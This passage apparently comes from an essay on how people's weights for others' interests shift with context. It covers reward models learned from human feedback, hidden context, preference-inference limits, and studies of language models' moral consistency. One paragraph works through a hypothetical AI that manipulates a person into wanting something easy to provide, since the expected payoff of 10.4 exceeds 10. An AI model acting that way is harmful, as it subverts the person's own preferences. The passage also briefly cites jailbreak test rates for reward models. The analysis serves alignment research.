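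| The value of outcomes for each person | Only if caring about others, or seeing them do well, is good for the person who cares |
| The agent's own preferences, as the only guide to what she ought to do | Yes |

A theory that counts self-regarding preferences equally fully counts the child's own interest in surviving, even if no donor responds to it. On such a theory, the answers in the bird survey are evidence about the people who gave them but don't measure what the birds are worth.

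Such theories still need people's preferences about their own lives to be reasonably stable. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who already owned a coffee mug gave it a median value of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money gave it a median value of $3.12. In another, workers ordering a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. So people's preferences about their own lives also vary with the setting. But the mug's value changed by a factor of about 2.3, while the implied weights of a rescuer and a refuser differ by a factor of 260 or more. A change of 2.3 times could reverse a close decision between X and Y, but it would hardly make a child's survival less important than an adult's new phone.

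Theories that base Ann's obligations on her own preferences have no such protection. On the figures used earlier, she ought to spend $5,500 to save a stranger if her w is 0.1, but not if it is 0.0001. In such a theory, the child's interest in surviving counts only through Ann's concern for the child. If the weight she gives the child depends on how somebody asked her, her obligation depends on that too.

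## What unstable weights mean for modelling human values in AI

Developers who want an AI system to act on human values have to infer those values from what people choose or say. The usual method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better of two answers. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which scores each answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the scores from people's actions, such as how they drive.

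Both methods usually assume that people choose an option more often the more they value it. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that someone chooses A is

e^u(A)/(e^u(A) + e^u(B)),

which is the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney studies in another form. It treats all the variation in a person's answers as random slips around fixed values. That works badly if her values shift with something that the reward model's inputs leave out.

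### One weight for two situations

Suppose a woman chooses many times whether to pay some amount to bring a stranger $10, with the amounts spread evenly between $0 and $9. In half of these choices her w is 0.8, perhaps because someone has just asked her in person, so she pays whenever the amount is $8 or less. In the other half her w is 0.1, so she pays only when the amount is $1 or less. The system's data include the amounts and her choices, but not the situations.

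In the combined data, she always pays amounts below $1, pays amounts between $1 and $8 half the time, and never pays more than $8. This pattern is symmetrical around $4.50, so the best single weight is 0.45.

| Cost of giving the stranger $10 | Her choice when w = 0.8 | Her choice when w = 0.1 | System's choice, w = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| $3 | Pay | Keep | Pay |
| $6 | Pay | Keep | Keep |
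| $8.50 | Keep | Keep | Keep |

If the system chooses for her, it will be wrong 39% of the time in each situation, too stingy in the first and too generous in the second. More data of the same kind won't reduce these errors. The fitted model also makes her look unreliable. It gives her about a 60% chance of paying $3, although she always pays it in one situation and never in the other.

### Hidden context

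Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was, what instructions she had, or a passing bias. In their example, a company asks the users of a college admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about a grant for low-income students. Most of the users are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This barely helps the well-off users and badly hurts the poorer students.

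Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(a, z) for the value of option a in hidden context z. The data show only how often a is chosen over another option b, averaged over contexts. The *Borda count* of a, named after a voting rule, is the average of these rates over all the options. They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda counts.

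A small change to the example shows two ways this can go wrong. Suppose 60% of the comparisons now come from situations in which the woman's w is 0.1.

| Option | She has | Stranger has | Value to her, w = 0.1 | Value to her, w = 0.8 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | $10 | $0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share | $7 | $10 | 8 | 15 | 10.8 |
| Share wastefully | $6 | $10 | 7 | 14 | 9.8 |

If the data cover only the first two options, keeping wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, although sharing has the higher average value. A comparison records which option she prefers but not how strongly.

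The designers then add the third option, which is always worse for her than ordinary sharing. Sharing beats it every time, while keeping beats it only 60% of the time. Sharing's average win rate against the other options is now 70%, compared with 60% for keeping, so sharing gets the higher score. Her values haven't changed, but the learned ranking has reversed because the designers included an option she would never choose.

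If hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value. A shift in w doesn't meet this condition, because it changes the value of sharing but not the value of keeping. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone. They don't claim that average value is always the right target, since a system that follows it could end up serving whoever has the most extreme preferences.

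Their own proposal is to learn a range of possible scores for each option. In one version, every option has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ[(μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ suggests that something hidden affects the option's value.

The test used a public set of ratings of chatbot answers, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores when a model learned only from the helpfulness ratings, 77% with only the harmlessness ratings, and 53% with both. The method therefore detected the conflict even though the models weren't told which ratings were which.

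The researchers then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of rating gave the harmful answer the higher score for 25% of these prompts. When the new models scored each answer near the bottom of its range, the figure fell to 20% or 13%, depending on the version. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. These results are good, but they are for reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

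Caution of this kind makes sense when the hidden disagreement is about harm, but it isn't neutral about concern for others. In the example, sharing is worth either 8 or 15 to the woman, and keeping is always worth 10. A system that scored sharing at 8 would always keep the money, so in effect it would adopt the lower weight.

### Wanting little or acting weakly

In the example so far, the woman has always chosen what she valued most at the time. But people also make mistakes, and a system that learns from their behaviour has to separate the mistakes from the values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a system can't do this from behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations.

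They describe a person with two components. The reward function R is what she wants, and the planner p, which includes her biases and lapses, turns R into behaviour. Her behaviour is p(R), and for any R there is some p that would produce the same behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer can't help identify R.

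A shopper walks round to another door to avoid a charity collector. At least five explanations fit all of her behaviour, and they have very different implications for a system meant to help her.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| To keep her money without having to refuse anyone | Sensibly | Directions to a door with no collector |
| To help the charity's beneficiaries | Weakly, because she gives in to the temptation to save money | A monthly donation that she doesn't have to think about |
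| Nothing | By rote | Nothing in particular |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Leaving her alone |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | By always picking the worst option | Stopping her |

The last three explanations are absurd, but preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The third explanation is that description plus a line specifying that she wants nothing. The fourth and fifth need only a few more lines, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

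Even if we choose the simplest explanation of her behaviour, we can't tell whether she wants to help the beneficiaries or hurt them. If a sensible explanation fits her behaviour, so does one that reverses both what she wants and how she pursues it, and the reversed explanation is hardly any longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are much more complex than the absurd ones, because they have to specify how strong every bias is. They don't prove this, and program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation was the shortest, but they would have to know the right explanation first. The proof doesn't show that the first two explanations in the table are equally simple. Even if one is shorter, that is little reason to think it is true of this shopper.

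People work out one another's motives every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do this because they share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. In their example, Alice calls in a game of poker. She may want to win and think her cards are probably better than Bob's. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same call. Watching her in other games might show which one she has, but only to an observer who already assumes a good deal about how people think.

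In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest one such assumption, *resource rationality*: that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. A system that assumed this could explain many errors as sensible shortcuts and give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. This approach is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that some assumption is necessary, and the assumption it uses is plausible.

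Trusting slow decisions is less helpful for modelling concern about others. A system that gave more weight to slow decisions would count a considered refusal to donate more than a rescue, since most Carnegie medallists say they didn't stop to think. Slowness can also be a sign of difficulty, as in Boerstler's kidney study, where people's slower decisions on the controversial pairs tended to be the less typical ones.

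### Adding the context

If the system doesn't know the situation, developers could include it in the data. In the first example, labelling each situation would let the system learn both 0.8 and 0.1 and choose correctly in each case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss reward models of this kind. Developers could train a separate model for each value, such as honesty or helpfulness, and combine the scores with different weights in different contexts. The user could select the context by choosing a mode.

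A system that weighted concern for others differently in each labelled situation would predict people's choices better, but it would also copy differences that people wouldn't defend. Given the right labels, it would learn to give less weight to a stranger's interests when people had the option of taking the stranger's money, even if they didn't take it. Someone would still have to decide which labels should affect what the system does. The system would also need a weight for situations that nobody has labelled, and it may not be possible to work one out from the known cases.

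A powerful system might also change the context to suit itself. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that can manipulate a person into wanting something easy to provide. Suppose giving her what she wants now is worth 10, while manipulating her is worth 50 if her new wants count as her real ones and 6 if they don't. If the system puts a 10% chance on the new wants counting, manipulation has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4, so the system manipulates her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think context-sensitive rewards may be adequate for systems with narrow tasks, which have fewer opportunities to change the context in this way.

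### What people would want on reflection

Another remedy is to learn from what people endorse after thinking about their choices. A system could show the woman that she paid $6 in one situation and refused to pay $3 in another, and ask whether she stands by both. It would then keep both weights or learn which one she rejects. This requires no theory of which influences are distortions, because she judges that herself.

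Her judgement may not be stable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which people's assessments of their own values depended on the order of the questions. They also cite an experiment in which Slovic and Tversky argued with participants about which answer to a puzzle was rational, and some participants reversed their earlier view. A defender can reply that a system could ask in several ways and act only on judgements that stay the same. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do where her judgements change, which may include most of the range between 0.1 and 0.8.

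The most ambitious version of this remedy is to work out what people would want if they could reflect far better than they can. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed this as a goal for an advanced AI. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were "more the people we wished we were". It would do this for all of humanity and act on the desires that converged.

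The condition that we be the people we wish we were is hard to apply to someone with unstable weights. In the parking lot, the shopper may wish she were less easily moved by collectors, and at the door she may wish she were more generous. The AI would need some basis for choosing which wish to start from.

It would also need to know how people should reflect. Wei Dai thinks this probably requires a breakthrough in *metaphilosophy*, the study of how to do philosophy, that produces an account of reflection convincing enough for everyone to accept. Without such an account, different ways of reflecting could lead to different conclusions, as Yudkowsky's multiplying and Dai's dividing did. A participant in the online discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* flatly denies that all human values would converge.

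Yudkowsky's proposal partly allows for unstable weights, since it counts only desires that converge. That would leave some choices undecided. The number would depend on how far apart the desires end up, which nobody has been able to observe.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role rather than people's preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. An AI tutor and a system that allocates kidneys would then follow different standards, and neither would need a general theory of what people want.

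They argue that RLHF already works more like this than its usual description suggests. Raters typically judge how well an answer follows the instructions or whether it is harmful. These judgements are about whether the answer is good of its kind, and don't reveal how much the rater cares about anything overall. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and adds that the ratings record the standards at the time developers collected them, and don't update as people and the world change.

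A norm can often remove the need to know w. An assistant that helps a woman with her finances doesn't have to work out whether her real weight for strangers is 0.8 or 0.1. A reasonable norm would be to make the donations she asks for, give her accurate information about charities, and not exploit situations in which she is easily persuaded. People may also differ less in their views about norms than in their behaviour, as they seemed to in the Zurich experiments by Lugrin and colleagues.

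But a norm for allocating kidneys still has to specify how much a dependent counts relative to a year of life, and people's views on that are unstable too. Agreement also favours the people who take part. Donors and developers could agree on a norm that asks very little of donors, and the children who need malaria nets would have no say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to include all the relevant stakeholders, but someone has to decide whose interests are relevant before the negotiation starts. Still, people can see a written norm, object to it and change it, which is hard to do with a weight inside a reward model.

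Developers can also train systems on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, a language model uses such principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and then trains on the revisions. The principles stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the model still has to apply them, and its judgements may depend on how somebody describes the case.

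### Whether language models have stable weights

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent language models' own choices are. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders, and fitted the same formula, with μ and σ, as Siththaranjan and colleagues.

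The larger models were more decisive and more consistent across different wordings of a comparison. They also produced fewer preference cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models with scale.

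The low rate of cycles is good evidence of an orderly ranking within one kind of question. But the researchers averaged over the order of the options, which hides some of the context dependence. A model that always chose the first option would average 50% and look indifferent. The low rate of cycles is similar to Andreoni and Miller's finding that students dividing tokens were very consistent while the task stayed the same.

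Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varied the descriptions of 302 dilemmas in which a model could follow or break a moral rule, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They wrote up to three variations of each with the help of another language model. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as "your family". They put every version to 22 models 60 times, varying the wording of the question and the order of the answers.

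In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Nearly all of them became more likely to break it in the variations, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that had followed the rule more strictly shifted about as much as the others. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than earlier ones, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek shifted more.

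The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of any dilemma.

| Change to the dilemma | Average shift in people towards breaking the rule | Rank among the models' average shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Victims are close to the decision-maker | 12.2 points | Smallest |
| Vivid description of suffering | 10.5 points | Middle |
| Benefits spelled out | 8.3 points | Largest |

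A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift in the same cases as they did. GPT-4o-mini matched the human majority or people's ambivalence in 65% of the original dilemmas, and its shifts correlated with people's at 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes, a small open model, matched in only 35%, but its correlations were 0.52 for benefits and 0.61 for suffering. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 20 dilemmas, but they suggest that developers can't assume a model's weights will vary as people's do just because its answers to a fixed set of dilemmas match theirs.

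Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they didn't test clearly irrelevant changes, such as an extra sentence about the weather. All three variations gave the models a reason to break the rule, so some of the shift might come from any added text favouring that choice. They cite Oh and Demberg (2025), who found that trivial format changes can alter models' moral judgements.

### When a shift is a fault

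A shift in weights caused by formatting is a fault in any system. A shift caused by a vivid description of suffering is harder to judge, because the description may contain new information. If hostages are in terror in both versions of a scenario and only one version mentions their screams, that detail adds nothing a careful reader wouldn't have assumed. But if the description shows that they are in more pain than the reader would have thought, the model should take that into account. Likewise, spelling out the benefits should matter to the model only if it adds something a careful reader wouldn't have assumed.

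Whether closeness should matter depends on the model's role. A parent can defend breaking a rule for her own child that she wouldn't break for a stranger's. A language model has no family, so any such defence has to rest on the relationships of the person it is helping. An assistant advising a father about his daughter can reasonably take his special obligations seriously, but a system allocating ambulances shouldn't send one sooner because the caller says the patient is his daughter. Sauter and Schirmer similarly suggest that a legal system may need to follow rules strictly, while a personal assistant may need to reflect a particular set of values.

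Copying the shifts in people's concern for others is therefore a poor general goal, since people also shift for reasons they wouldn't defend. Sauter and Schirmer describe two alternatives: refusing to answer moral dilemmas and applying rules rigidly. Refusing is safe in a conversation, but a system that has to allocate something can't refuse, and a rigid rule ignores differences that matter.

They also show that developers can adjust the shifts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they calculated how the model's internal activity differed between the original dilemmas and the variations. Adding this difference made the model more sensitive to context, and subtracting it reduced that sensitivity or even reversed the shift. The adjustment lowered scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 percentage points. They tried this on only one small model, and a single setting for suffering or closeness can't distinguish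 cases where that factor should matter from cases where it shouldn't.

Language models are easier to test than people. Researchers can put two versions of a dilemma to the same model in separate sessions, so the first answer can't affect the second, and the model doesn't tire or change between them. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change in description caused the difference, and the developers can ask whether they would defend it.
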